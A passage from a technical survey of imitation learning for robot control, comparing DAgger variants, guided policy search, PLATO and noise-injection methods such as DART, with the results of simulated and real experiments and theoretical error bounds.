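The usual countermeasure is a *warm start*, in which the solver begins from its solution for the previous step, shifted forward by one step, instead of from a fresh guess. This saves computing time and makes the solver likely to keep to the same route during a run. Different runs can still conflict, because one may have settled on the left route and another on the right before they reach the same state.

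With DAgger, it is also unclear whether the solver should start from the expert's previous solution or the learner's. Pereira, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *MPC-Inspired Neural Network Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, trained learners that output a whole sequence of actions and, like an MPC controller, revise it at every step. DAgger's logic suggests that the expert should improve the learner's current sequence, because that is the situation the learner is in. However, they got better results by letting the expert start from its own previous solution. They justify this by assuming that the expert's answer depends only on the state and not on the starting guess. That is reasonable if there is one optimum, but at the pillar, the expert might keep recommending the left while the learner is already going around the right.

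Sacks and Boots (2022), in *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control*, avoid the ambiguity by giving the learner the current plan as an input. Their expert is a sampling-based MPC controller, which tries random variations of its plan and moves the plan toward those that score better. The learner uses a network to update the plan with far fewer samples. Behavior cloning worked poorly in their preliminary tests because of covariate shift, so they switched to DAgger. At every step, the expert and the learner start from the same shifted plan. The expert may label the same state differently when the plans differ, but these labels don't conflict because the plan is part of the learner's input.

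Other approaches change the solver or the form of the policy:

- Solving each problem from two starting guesses, as Le Hellard and colleagues do, makes it less likely that neighboring states get different routes.
- An expert that tracks a fixed reference trajectory, like the one used for drone acrobatics, has less freedom to choose a route in the first place.
- The policy in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), which learned from a sampling-based planner, outputs several candidate trajectories with an estimated collision risk for each. A learner of this kind can represent both ways around the pillar without averaging them.

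### When the expert sees more than the learner

When the expert uses information that the learner doesn't have, its labels can look contradictory to the learner even if they are consistent given that information.

*IndustryNav* (Li, Li et al., 2025) trained a navigation policy with DAgger in 24 simulated warehouses with moving forklifts, robots and workers. The expert was A*, a search algorithm that finds an optimal route through a grid, and it planned on a top-down image of the whole warehouse. The learner received a depth image from the robot's camera and the coordinates of the robot and the goal. If A* turns left because a shelf blocks the aisle further on, the learner's image may show only a clear aisle, with nothing to explain the label "turn left".

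For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy through trial and error without copying an expert. A run counted as a success if the robot ended within two meters of the goal:

| Test | DAgger | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 warehouses | 52% | 74% |
| Six warehouses, included in training | 46% | 67% |
| The same six, excluded from training | 25% | 42% |

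A* reached every goal in the test on all 24 warehouses, so the DAgger policy reproduced only about half of its expert's success, even though A* could supply as many labels as training needed. Missing information probably explains part of this gap. PPO doesn't have to imitate turns that depend on information it doesn't observe, and it can learn a strategy that suits its own sensors. But Li and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what each policy observes. They also didn't test plain behavior cloning, so it's unclear how much DAgger gained from labeling the learner's own states.

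The drop in unfamiliar warehouses is a separate limitation, and PPO's performance dropped there too. DAgger collects the states that the learner reaches in the training environments, and its guarantee doesn't extend to other buildings. These results come from only 24 test routes, so 25% is six successes.

Gawas and colleagues varied how much the expert knew when assigning patients to physicians. One kind of expert knew exactly who would arrive later. Others did not, and planned for either a single scenario or several possible ones. DAgger brought a meaningful improvement mainly when the expert had full information. With the other experts, a single round of demonstrations was enough for good results. The best policies came from experts that weighed several scenarios, which suggests that it is better to have the expert plan under the learner's uncertainty than to query a fully informed expert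 more often. But a scheduling problem has no unstable dynamics, so the good results from a single round of demonstrations may not carry over to a quadrotor.

### Letting the expert take over

Basic DAgger lets the learner continue until the run ends, even if it is about to crash. *SafeDAgger*, by Zhang and Cho, hands control to the expert when the situation becomes unsafe and adds only the states from those interventions to the dataset. This protects the machine and requires fewer labels, because the expert doesn't have to label states the learner already handles well.

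*Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (Pua and Khadiv, 2024) adapted both methods to a simulated four-legged robot trotting at up to 0.3 meters per second. The learner issued commands 1,000 times a second, while the MPC expert updated its plan 20 times a second. Labeling every state was impractical, so their version of DAgger picked about five states from each five-second run, let the expert take over for one second from each, and recorded what it did. The data therefore contain stretches of recovery instead of isolated labels.

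In this version of SafeDAgger, the expert took over when the robot's body tilted more than 25 degrees or sank below 15 centimeters, or when a joint left its permitted range. It then kept control for at least two seconds. The expert also took over for one more second after each run, to provide useful data when the robot was safe but had stopped walking.

Both methods started from the same set of expert runs and went through ten rounds. Three results stand out:

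- **Failures during training.** With the safety rule, more than 5% of the runs failed only in the first round. With the plain version, the failure rate rose as the expert's share of control fell. In the variant where that share halved every round, it stayed above 5% after the second round. The two counts differ slightly, since a failure under the safety rule meant that the solver diverged, while the plain version also counted falls.
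- **Use of the expert.** Under the safety rule, the expert was in control about 10% of the time in every round.
- **Pushes.** The robot trained by behavior cloning tolerated weaker pushes than the robots trained by the two iterative methods. The version with the safety rule did slightly better than the plain one for most directions.

Behavior cloning did well on other measures. It succeeded almost 90% of the time when test runs started from disturbed postures, about as often as the best iterative methods, and it followed the desired speed best overall. One likely reason is that Pua and Khadiv also disturbed the robot's starting posture in the expert runs used for behavior cloning, so those runs already contained recoveries. The experiment therefore compares DAgger with a fairly strong form of behavior cloning, and DAgger's remaining advantage was in reacting to pushes during the run.

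In the experiment, policies were less robust and followed the desired speed less accurately when the expert's share of control shrank by a fifth each round instead of by half. At the slower rate, the expert still had 41% of the control in the fifth round, compared with 6% at the faster rate. Pua and Khadiv suspect that so much help kept the learner from reaching the states it needed to learn about.

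### Corrections by a person

Many tasks lack an optimizer that can judge when to step in, or one that can solve the task at all. In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person watches the learner, takes over when it gets into trouble, and steers normally for a while. This is much easier than naming the right action for a frozen state or sharing control with a learner that takes over at random moments.

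Each intervention covers more than the state where it begins. If a person in the one-dimensional system takes over at an offset of ten centimeters and halves it at every step, the recording also shows the right response at five centimeters, 2.5 centimeters and so on. But the person has to watch continuously and may react too late for the system to recover. Their corrections can also have the faults of human demonstrations described earlier, such as a constant pull to one side.

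*RaC* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to long manipulation tasks. When the robot seems about to fail, the operator first moves it back to a familiar state, then demonstrates how to complete the current part of the task. The learner trains on both the recovery and the correction. If the operator only continued from the bad state, the learner would get no examples of backing out and trying again.

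### Keeping only the way back

An algorithm can also replace the person in HG-DAgger. In *InfraVLA*, Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) did this for a warehouse robot that receives images from ceiling cameras as well as its own. They started from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns images and instructions into movements, and trained it on routes planned by A*. The ceiling cameras give the learner much of the information available to the planner, such as which aisles are blocked.

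After this first stage, they collected recoveries in simulation:

1. The learner starts near a point where the route depends on what the ceiling cameras show, and drives until it is more than 50 centimeters from the demonstrated path.
2. A* takes over at a random step between the last moment when the robot was within five centimeters of the path and the moment when it crossed the 50-centimeter limit.
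3. A* drives the robot back to within five centimeters of the path.
4. Only this return goes into the training data.

Leaving out the drift makes sense because it contains the learner's mistakes. DAgger would keep the states from the drift but replace the learner's actions with the expert's. The route after the return can also be left out, since the original demonstrations already cover it. Taking over at a random point provides returns from both small and large deviations, and driving back to the demonstrated path avoids having a planner suddenly switch to another route.

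In one task, the robot had to get around forklifts that blocked one or two aisles. Vierling and colleagues tested it in 72 scenarios:

| Training | Reached the goal | Took the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| 5,000 more steps, no recoveries | 75.0% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 more steps, 6 recoveries | 100% | 91.7% |
| 5,000 more steps, 24 recoveries | 100% | 95.8% |

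Adding six short recoveries to almost seven hours of demonstrations had this effect, but the training procedure repeated the recoveries until they made up half of the samples in the second stage. The row without recoveries rules out the extra training time as the explanation, though each result comes from a single training run.

The recovery data fixed a more specific problem than gradual drift. In the A* demonstrations, every crossing to the opposite aisle began with the same slight turn at the same spot, so the learner used its own heading to decide whether to cross and ignored the ceiling cameras. Any small accidental turn could therefore send it across. Vierling and colleagues confirmed this by combining the robot's view from one run with the ceiling images from another, and the predictions followed the robot's view. In the recovery data, the heading no longer revealed the route, so the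 learner had to use the cameras. A less precise driver than A* might not have left this misleading clue.

Success also rose from 33.3% to 88.9% in a separate test of 18 scenarios with blocking patterns that were not in the training data. In a second task, finding a named object, the robot already succeeded every time after the first stage. Recovery data still increased its average closest distance to the shelves from 0.71 to 1.27 meters, near the 1.47 meters of the demonstrations.

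Vierling and colleagues skipped this second stage on a real four-legged robot. The test area was small and most failures were wrong decisions at the start, so the learner rarely drifted far enough to provide recoveries. They tried recording returns from starting points they had chosen, but this made the policy worse. This is weak evidence because they give no figures, but it fits the idea behind DAgger that corrections are most useful in the states the learner reaches.

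## Adapting the optimizer to the learner

DAgger does not change the expert, even when the learner is too unreliable to run safely or cannot reproduce the expert's actions. When the expert is a trajectory optimizer, engineers can change it by adding a penalty to its cost function for departing from what the learner would do. The optimizer still plans to complete the task, but its trajectories now pass through states the learner is likely to reach and use actions the learner can more easily reproduce.

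### A penalty on disagreement

Take the one-dimensional system x' = 1.1x + u again, with a learner that ignores the offset and always outputs an action û of one millimeter. From the offset x, the adapted expert chooses the action u that minimizes

u² + 1.2(1.1x + u)² + w(u − û)²

The first term is the cost of the action, the second is the lowest possible cost from the next offset onward, and the third is the penalty, with weight w. The solution is a weighted average of what the original expert and the learner would do:

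u = [2.2 · (−0.6x) + w · û] / (2.2 + w)

Starting from x = 0, a run of 50 steps then looks like this:

| Penalty weight w | Growth factor per step | Final offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original expert) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 mm |
| 11 | 1.0 | 42 mm |
| Infinite (learner in control) | 1.1 | 1.16 m |

Without the penalty, the recording contains only the useless pair (0, 0). With an infinite penalty weight, the system drifts as far as it does when the learner alone controls a DAgger round. Intermediate weights produce offsets to learn from while the expert keeps the system near the path, but above w = 11 the expert no longer stabilizes the system.

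The engineer also has to choose the labels. Using the original expert's actions, −0.6x, gives the learner the right gain immediately. If the adapted expert's actions are the labels instead, then with w = 2.2 the learner reaches a gain of −0.3 in the first round. In the next round the adapted expert's gain is halfway between −0.3 and −0.6, so the learner reaches −0.45, and so on. This is slower, but the labels never differ much from what the learner already does, which can help if the learner cannot reproduce the original expert.

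### Guided policy search

*Guided policy search*, which Levine and Koltun introduced in 2013, uses the adapted expert's actions as labels. It has many variants, and the simplest to state comes from Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*. Each starting state i has its own local controller p_i, which is a feedback rule like the one from iterative LQR with some Gaussian noise added to the action. A single network π_θ has to imitate all of these controllers. The method alternates between two steps:

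1. **Control step.** For each starting state, find the controller p_i with the lowest expected total cost, subject to D(p_i, π_θ) ≤ ε.
2. **Supervised step.** Adjust the network's parameters θ to minimize the sum of D(p_i, π_θ) over all starting states.

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two policies that add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ, each step adds to D the squared difference between their average actions, divided by 2σ². Limiting D to ε therefore has the same effect as the quadratic penalty above. The solver converts this limit into a penalty by minimizing the cost plus λ(D − ε) and adjusting the weight λ until the controller satisfies the limit.

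*Mirror descent* is a general optimization method that takes a limited step toward lower cost and then returns to the nearest permitted solution. Here the control step lowers the cost, and the supervised step returns to the nearest policy that the network can represent.

A small ε keeps the controllers close to the network, so it can follow them, but progress is slow. With a large ε, the controllers may improve quickly in ways the network fails to copy. They may also leave the region in which the solver's linear approximation of the dynamics is accurate. One of Montgomery and Levine's rules adjusts the limit after every round:

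new ε = ε × predicted improvement / (2 × shortfall)

The shortfall is how much worse the new network does than the solver predicted for the controllers. If the solver predicts a cost reduction of 10 and the network achieves 9, the limit becomes five times as large. If the network achieves no reduction, the limit is halved.

With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and a convex supervised step, the network improves in every round. For other systems, Montgomery and Levine only bound how much worse the network can be than the controllers. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the divergence is at most e in every state, the extra cost is at most

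√(2e) · T(T + 2)

For T = 100 and a divergence of one millionth, this gives about 14 out of a possible 100. Montgomery and Levine acknowledge that the bound is very loose and that optimizing it directly makes learning very slow.

### Inserting a peg without knowing where the hole is

Adapting the labels should help most when the learner has less information than the expert. In one of Montgomery and Levine's simulated tasks, a robot arm with seven joints had to insert a peg into a tight hole in one of four possible positions. The local controllers received the position of the hole, but the network did not. Controllers that each moved straight to their own hole would give the network four conflicting labels for the same starting posture. The network has to search for the hole, and the penalty pushes the controllers toward movements that one network can reproduce for all four positions.

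After 12 rounds, the best version of the new method succeeded 11 times out of 12 (92%), compared with 9 out of 12 (75%) for an earlier form of guided policy search. This difference could easily be chance. When the network instead of the controllers moved the arm during data collection, the success rate was only 58%.

Montgomery and Levine say that the network could not have succeeded without adapted controllers. That is plausible, but they compared only versions of guided policy search, so the experiment does not measure how much the adaptation contributed.

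The penalty should also reduce the conflict at a pillar, where a local solver may pass on the left from one starting state and on the right from a nearby one. Once the network tends to pass on one side, the penalty is higher for trajectories on the other. But small steps could also keep all the controllers on the worse side, since the method never compares trajectories that are far apart.

### Replanning during training flights

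Guided policy search normally computes its controllers in advance and runs them on the machine. If the dynamics model is wrong, an unstable machine can crash before the next round corrects the controller. To address this, *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search* (Zhang, Kahn and colleagues, 2015) uses MPC to fly the aircraft during training. An offline optimizer first plans a 7.5-second trajectory. At each step, MPC then replans a shorter stretch, with a cost that penalizes departures from the planned states and from the actions the network would choose.

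They trained a simulated quadrotor to fly around a single cylinder and then tested the network in a forest of cylinders. The MPC used the exact state, while the network had 30 laser distance readings and no position. They compared controllers computed offline with the MPC version, for several errors in the model:

| Model error | Training crashes, offline | Training crashes, MPC | Test flight, offline | Test flight, MPC |
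|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 57 s | 53 s |
| Aircraft 3.3% heavier than expected | 1 | 0 | 11 s | 34 s |
| Two rotors with an 8% speed error | 46 | 0 | 60 s | 96 s |
| All parameters rounded to one digit | Too many to finish | 0 | – | 61 s |

With the offline controllers, the rotor error caused a crash in roughly one in eight of the 360 training flights. In a second experiment, in a hallway, it caused 76 crashes in 120 flights. MPC had no crashes in either experiment.

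The evidence on the finished policies is weaker. Each flight time is an average of 20 flights that varied widely, and in the hallway without model errors the offline version flew longer (46 seconds compared with 35). The experiment shows the value of replanning during data collection, but it does not test whether adapting the expert helps, because all the versions included the penalty for disagreeing with the network.

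### PLATO

Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, separated the two roles of the expert. An adapted MPC chooses the actions that the aircraft executes, and an unmodified MPC labels the states it reaches. At each step t, the adapted MPC minimizes

J_t(π) + λ · D(π, π_θ)

where J_t is the expected cost from the current state onward. The divergence D covers only the current action, because the learner acts on camera images or laser readings and the MPC cannot predict what these will be later. The one-dimensional example above works the same way.

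The methods differ in who acts and who provides the labels:

| Method | Executed actions | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Original expert | Original expert |
| DAgger | Mixture of original expert and learner | Original expert |
| DAgger with coaching | Mixture of original expert and learner | Adapted expert |
| Guided policy search | Usually adapted expert | Adapted expert |
| PLATO | Adapted expert | Original expert |

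PLATO limits crashes because the adapted MPC weighs the penalty for deviating from the learner against the consequences of each action. In open air, following the learner carries little risk, so the MPC mostly follows it. If the learner is about to steer into a tree, the collision cost outweighs the penalty and the MPC turns away. DAgger's mixture does not account for these consequences, so at β = 0.5 the learner still chooses half of the actions, even just before a tree.

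Kahn and colleagues tested this with a simulated quadrotor flying through a winding canyon at six meters per second and a dense forest at two meters per second. The learner received either 30 laser readings or a camera image of 5 by 20 pixels. Each training round consisted of two minutes of flight. They trained ten policies with each method and tested every policy in 20 flights after each round.

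PLATO averaged less than one crash per training round, about as few as the unmodified MPC. DAgger and coaching crashed substantially more often once the expert's share of control fell. Some versions of DAgger eventually flew about as long as PLATO without crashing, but they took more rounds. When the training environment switched from the canyon to the forest, methods that let the learner fly crashed many times because the learner had never seen trees. PLATO still averaged less than one crash per episode.

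These experiments also compared PLATO with cloning from an unmodified MPC. PLATO learned faster than the other methods and performed at least as well in the end. This is better evidence for adapting the expert than the two earlier studies provide, although it all comes from simulation.

Kahn and colleagues prove a bound like DAgger's, linear in the horizon T if the expert recovers quickly. For the proof, they choose λ large enough to keep the divergence between the adapted MPC and the learner below about 1/T² in every state. With T = 100 and a constant of 1 in this condition, the MPC's average action could differ from the learner's by only 1.4% of the standard deviation of the learner's noise, which would leave it little room to avoid a tree. In practice, they recommend starting with λ = 0 and increasing it until the MPC's flying starts to worsen, so the guarantee probably does not cover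 the settings that make training safe.

PLATO takes its labels from the original expert, so it also does not resolve contradictions that arise when the expert sees more than the learner. It solves the problem of which states to visit, whereas guided policy search also changes what the learner has to imitate.

### Between cloning and DAgger

Varying PLATO's penalty weight λ gives a continuous range of methods, from behavior cloning at λ = 0 to DAgger as λ grows without limit. POLISH, the algorithm introduced in *Efficient Imitation Learning with Local Trajectory Optimization* (Song, Songhori and colleagues, 2020), instead treats both methods as forms of local trajectory optimization, which allows it to interpolate between them. Song and colleagues report that POLISH trained up to 14 times faster than methods that plan globally, and that its policies outperformed strong baselines in imitation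 and reinforcement learning.

### Adapting demonstrations after the fact

If the optimizer is no longer available, an engineer can still adapt its recordings. Xie, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation Learning via Simultaneous Optimization of Policies and Auxiliary Trajectories*, add a second set of trajectories that can move during training. With s_t as the recorded states and z_t as the movable ones, their method, CoDE, minimizes

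Σ ‖s_t − z_t‖² + λ Σ ‖z_{t+1} − f(z_t, π_θ(z_t))‖²

The first term keeps the movable trajectory near the demonstration. The second makes it one the learner would produce under the known dynamics f. If a demonstration contains a corner too sharp for a smooth network to reproduce, the movable trajectory rounds it off, and the network learns the rounded version.

A simulated robot arm had to reach a target around an obstacle. With 240 demonstrations, behavior cloning produced policies that missed the target by 78 centimeters on average and had a 49% collision rate, compared with two centimeters and 5% for CoDE. Xie and colleagues attribute cloning's poor results mainly to the narrow range of speeds in the demonstrations, rather than to movements that the network couldn't represent. CoDE may therefore have helped partly because its trajectories changed during training and exposed the network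 to more states.

### When the learner holds the expert back

An expert that adapts to a limited learner can get worse without helping the learner. Suppose the learner in the one-dimensional system cannot represent any gain stronger than −0.2. With w = 2.2, the expert settles at −0.4, halfway between the learner's gain and its own original gain. Starting from an offset of 1, the expert's cost rises from 1.2 to about 1.37. The learner does not improve, because −0.2 is its closest approximation to both the original and the adapted expert.

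In other tasks, the expert has to give up some reward to adapt to the learner. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes a choice between two doors that are equally likely to be correct. Opening the correct door earns 2 if it is the left one and 1 if it is the right one. The expert knows which door is correct and earns 1.5 on average. A learner that imitates the expert without this information chooses at random and earns 0.75 on average, although always opening the left door would earn 1.

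If the learner pulls the expert back to a shared policy after every improvement, the larger reward gradually moves both toward the left door. The expert's average reward falls to 1, but the learner's rises to 1. The penalty is therefore useful when the learner could learn a better policy than its closest copy of the best expert. In the limited-gain example, the closest copy was already the best policy the learner could learn.

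### What these methods require

All of these methods need an expert whose objective the engineer can change, which rules out human experts and planners with a fixed interface. PLATO and MPC-guided policy search also need at least a rough dynamics model, and they need the exact state during training, for example from a motion capture system. Some forms of guided policy search can work without a prior model by fitting linear dynamics to runs on the real machine.

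Guided policy search usually has to return the robot to the same few starting states, because each local controller is valid only near its own trajectory. Kahn and colleagues point out that such resets would be impossible for a robot learning to move through a crowd, since everyone would have to walk the same paths again. PLATO replans from wherever the robot is, so it needs no resets.

### Recent uses

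Few publications from 2025 and 2026 adapt a trajectory optimizer in this way. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the usual approach as recording MPC data offline and fitting a network to it. *GCImOpt* (2026) takes much the same approach, training small networks on a fixed set of optimal trajectories. One likely reason so few adapt the optimizer is that much training now takes place in simulation, where a crash does no damage and DAgger is simpler to set up.

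*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) retains part of the idea. An MPC expert searches for better actions using a learned dynamics model, and a network both imitates the expert and guides its search.

Adapting the expert to the learner is more common when the expert is itself a network trained by reinforcement learning and has information the learner lacks. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) subtracts the estimated disagreement with the learner from the expert's reward. Li and colleagues present their method as a descendant of guided policy search. It raises the penalty weight when the expert gets too far ahead of the learner and lowers it when the two are close.

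*RAIL* (2026) reports that such gains for the learner can make the expert perform worse, and describes this as a trade-off between doing the task well and being easy to imitate. In two of its tasks, a learner trained by reinforcement learning alone did better than the other comparison methods, so imitating an expert hindered learning there.

Engineers can also adapt an expert by hand. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), an entry in a robot manipulation competition, traced each of the learner's failures to the expert's behavior. For example, the expert sometimes waited up to 25 steps for an object to settle, but the learner planned only eight steps at a time and got stuck in the pause. The expert also opened its gripper abruptly. When the learner did the same one step too early, the object turned by 12 to 15 degrees, more than the ten degrees the task allowed. The developers fixed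 such problems by changing the expert instead of adding special rules to the learner.

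## Disturbing the expert while it demonstrates

DAgger and PLATO use the current learner to decide which states the system visits, so the engineer has to alternate between training and data collection. *Noise injection* collects recovery data without using the learner. A random disturbance pushes the system off the path during the demonstration, and the expert has to bring it back. The engineer can collect all the data before training the learner by ordinary behavior cloning.

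### One disturbed run

Each step of a disturbed demonstration works like this:

1. The expert observes the state x_t and chooses an action, u_t = π*(x_t).
2. The software adds random noise σz_t to the action and executes the sum.
3. The recording pairs x_t with the intended action u_t, without the noise.
4. The system moves to x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t + σz_t), where the expert chooses its next action.

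The number σ sets the size of the noise, and z_t is a random vector of length at most 1, drawn independently at each step.

In the one-dimensional system x' = 1.1x + u with the expert u = −0.6x, a disturbed run from x = 0 might begin as follows, in centimeters:

| Step | Offset | Intended action (recorded) | Noise | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
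| 3 | 0.1 | −0.06 | +0.7 | +0.64 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.45 | −0.2 | −0.65 |

Every recorded pair lies exactly on the line u = −0.6x, so any pair with a nonzero offset determines the gain. Without noise, all four pairs would have been (0, 0).

Deviations caused by the noise also continue throughout the run, whereas those from varied starting states soon fade. The spread of the offsets settles at about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the demonstrations contain as much recovery data at step 40 as at step 5. This is the main advantage over varied starts on a figure of eight, where the right response changes along the path.

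### Recording the intended action

If the software stored the executed actions instead, the same run would give the pairs (0, 1.0), (1.0, −1.0), (0.1, 0.64) and (0.75, −0.65). The errors in these actions average out in a large dataset, as a human demonstrator's independent slips do, but they increase the amount of data the learner needs.

There is a theoretical reason to record the noisy actions anyway. The log-loss guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not hold for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. Adding Gaussian noise to the expert's actions restores the guarantee, because the actions then have a smooth distribution that a learner can match approximately. Zhang and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The guarantee then describes how well the learner imitates the noisy expert, which is not the policy the engineer wants. And for very flexible policy classes, the learner may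 need much more data when the noise is small.

They also tested the two kinds of label on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six actions between −1 and 1. At σ = 1, the noise changes each action by about 0.4, a large disturbance on that scale. Learners trained on the noisy labels failed catastrophically, while learners trained on the intended actions did better than learners trained without noise. Both kinds of label came from disturbed runs, so the two groups differed only in their labels.

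### How large the noise has to be

No learner fits its data perfectly, so the noise must be large enough that a seriously wrong gain would cause more error than training normally leaves. Suppose the learner's actions in the one-dimensional system are typically wrong by one millimeter on the recorded states, entirely because its gain is wrong. The gain can be off by only 0.09 if the noise has a standard deviation of one centimeter, but by 0.87 if it is one millimeter. In the second case, the gain could be +0.27 instead of −0.6, and offsets would grow by 37% per step, even though the training error is the same in both cases.

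With too much noise, the expert may fail or spend the run in states that a competent learner would never visit. The best noise level therefore depends on the learner's accuracy and how much disturbance the expert can tolerate.

### DART

Laskey, Lee and colleagues developed the best-known early form of noise injection in 2017. Their method, *DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), chooses the noise so that the disturbed expert makes errors like the learner's. It works in rounds. After training a learner on the data so far, the engineer compares its actions with the expert's on demonstrated states and computes the covariance matrix of the differences:

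Σ = average of (π_θ(x) − u)(π_θ(x) − u)ᵀ

The next demonstrations use Gaussian noise with a covariance proportional to Σ. If a quadrotor's learner gets the thrust wrong more often than the tilt, the noise mostly disturbs the thrust. The engineer sets the overall size of the noise by guessing how large the final learner's errors will be.

That guess matters because the measured errors can be misleading. A learner trained on the recording from x = 0 has a gain of 0 and makes no error on the demonstrated states. Noise matched to that measured error would be zero, so the next round would again show no recovery.

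DART keeps the expert in control, which makes data collection safer than with DAgger. On a simulated humanoid, Laskey and colleagues found that DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the expert. When they had people teach a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better than behavior cloning on average.

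Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a distilled version of DART without the rounds. It uses noise of one fixed size, equally strong in every action direction, and no information about the learner. They also analyze why such crude noise can be enough.

### Errors enter through the actions

The learner's mistakes affect the state only through its actions, and noise added to the expert's actions affects the state in the same way. If a small error in an action has a large effect later in the run, a small disturbance to that action does too, and the recording then shows how the expert corrects for it.

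The controllability Gramian, which came up earlier, measures this. A disturbance σz_s at step s first moves the state by B_sσz_s, where B_s is the slope of the dynamics with respect to the action. The expert's closed loop then multiplies this deviation by A + BK at every later step. Adding up the contributions of all the steps before t gives

W_t = Σ_{s<t} (M_{s,t}B_s)(M_{s,t}B_s)ᵀ

where M_{s,t} is the product of the matrices A + BK from step s + 1 to step t − 1. If the noise has variance σ² in every action direction, the deviations at step t have a covariance of about σ²W_t. For the one-dimensional expert, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 1.33. Its square root is the factor of 1.15 given above.

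Small action errors have large effects in the directions where W_t has large eigenvalues. Random noise spreads the data most widely in these directions, and adding it doesn't require computing the matrix. An eigenvalue of zero means that, to a first approximation, actions have no influence in that direction. For example, the state of a quadrotor that follows a truck might include the truck's position. Noise on the thrust doesn't move the truck, but it doesn't need to, because the learner's mistakes don't move it either.

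Undisturbed recordings from the two systems in Simchowitz and colleagues' challenging pair are identical, so no number of them can show which system produced them. A single disturbed step can, because if noise pushes p to one centimeter while q is zero, the expert responds with u_p = −1.25 centimeters in system 1 and +0.94 centimeters in system 2.

### A thinner tube

The condition of Pfrommer and colleagues described earlier requires the learner to match the expert everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the path. In a system with many state variables, action noise may reach only some of the directions in that tube. Zhang and colleagues prove that a thinner tube is enough, with a width of ε in the directions that actions can reach and a constant times ε² in the others.

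The tube needs some width in the other directions because the system is not exactly linear. Through the curvature of the dynamics and the policies, a deviation of size ε can cause deviations in those directions, but only of order ε². The learner's actions may still differ from the expert's by up to ε(1 − ρ)/C, where C and ρ are the stability constants of the expert's closed loop.

Even in a reachable direction, a moderately wrong response does little harm if the corresponding eigenvalue of W_t is small enough. The learner therefore doesn't need data that vary in every direction, although classical methods for identifying a system and the spread-data theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues both require such data.

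### Why some runs should stay undisturbed

It can help to leave some demonstrations undisturbed, because the learner will later run without injected noise, and disturbed runs can miss the states it then visits.

Zhang and colleagues show this with the system x' = x + u and the expert u = −x, in several dimensions. Without noise, the expert reaches the origin in one step and stays there. When noise is added, the expert cancels the previous offset at each step, so the new state is just the latest disturbance, σz. If z is uniformly distributed over a ball, it rarely falls near the center in high dimensions. The chance of landing within half the radius is one in eight with three dimensions, one in 64 with six, and about one in a million with 20.

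The recordings may therefore contain no states near the origin. A smooth learner can match the expert on every recorded state, yet its action at the origin can still be off by up to roughly C_πσ², where C_π limits the curvature of the policies. In an undisturbed run, this learner reaches the origin and then moves away again. The resulting squared error grows with σ⁴, so doubling the noise multiplies it by 16. A single undisturbed demonstration would reveal the mistake.

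The example matters most for machines with many action dimensions. A quadrotor with three would get many small disturbances, unless the engineer used noise of constant magnitude, which is never near zero.

The consequences for choosing σ are considerable. For learners trained only on disturbed runs, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound of the form

(on-expert error)/σ² + constant × σ²

apart from a common factor that includes the horizon. (It assumes that the noise reaches every direction of the state space.) The first term favors large noise and the second favors small noise. If the on-expert error is 0.0001 and the constant is 1, the best choice is σ = 0.1, which gives 0.02. Adding undisturbed runs removes the second term, so the engineer can use larger noise. At σ = 0.5, the remaining term is only 0.0004.

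Zhang and colleagues therefore leave a share α of the n demonstrations undisturbed and add noise to the rest. The undisturbed runs show the learner what to do on the path, and the noisy ones show how the expert's response changes nearby. Together they work like a finite-difference estimate of the expert's derivative, which behavior cloning on the path alone does not determine.

### The guarantee

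The main result, Theorem 2, covers a mixture with equal shares of disturbed and undisturbed runs:

execution error ≤ c · (T/σ²) · on-expert error on the mixture

Here the execution error is the expected sum of squared differences in state and action between the learner's run and the expert's, with each step's contribution capped at 1. The on-expert error is the sum of the learner's squared action errors over a run drawn from the mixture. The constant c depends on how stable and smooth the system and policies are.

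The system may be unstable without control, as long as it is incrementally stable under the expert. This is the setting in which undisturbed demonstrations can leave every learner with exponentially growing errors. With noise injection, the factor in front of the on-expert error grows only in proportion to T. (The on-expert error is itself a sum over T steps, so with a fixed error per step the whole bound grows with T².)

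Doubling the noise reduces the bound to a quarter, in line with the gain example above. This works only up to a noise level that depends on how strongly the dynamics and the policies curve, because the linear approximations in the proof no longer hold beyond it.

A more detailed version of the bound has two parts. The first is the learner's error on undisturbed runs, multiplied by a factor that does not grow with the horizon. The second measures how often the learner's error on the mixture exceeds a threshold proportional to σ. Once these large errors are rare, the horizon has little effect and further disturbed runs add little. An engineer therefore needs enough disturbed demonstrations, but their exact share matters less.

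The theorem doesn't give a usable noise level for a real machine, because the permitted range depends on constants that engineers rarely know. It also doesn't guarantee a low on-expert error. The learner has to fit a wider range of states than with undisturbed data, and a small network may fit them less accurately.

### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues compared noise injection with DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated robot that has to walk without falling. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the learners were networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Each run lasted up to 300 steps. The team trained five learners for each setting and tested them on 100 runs.

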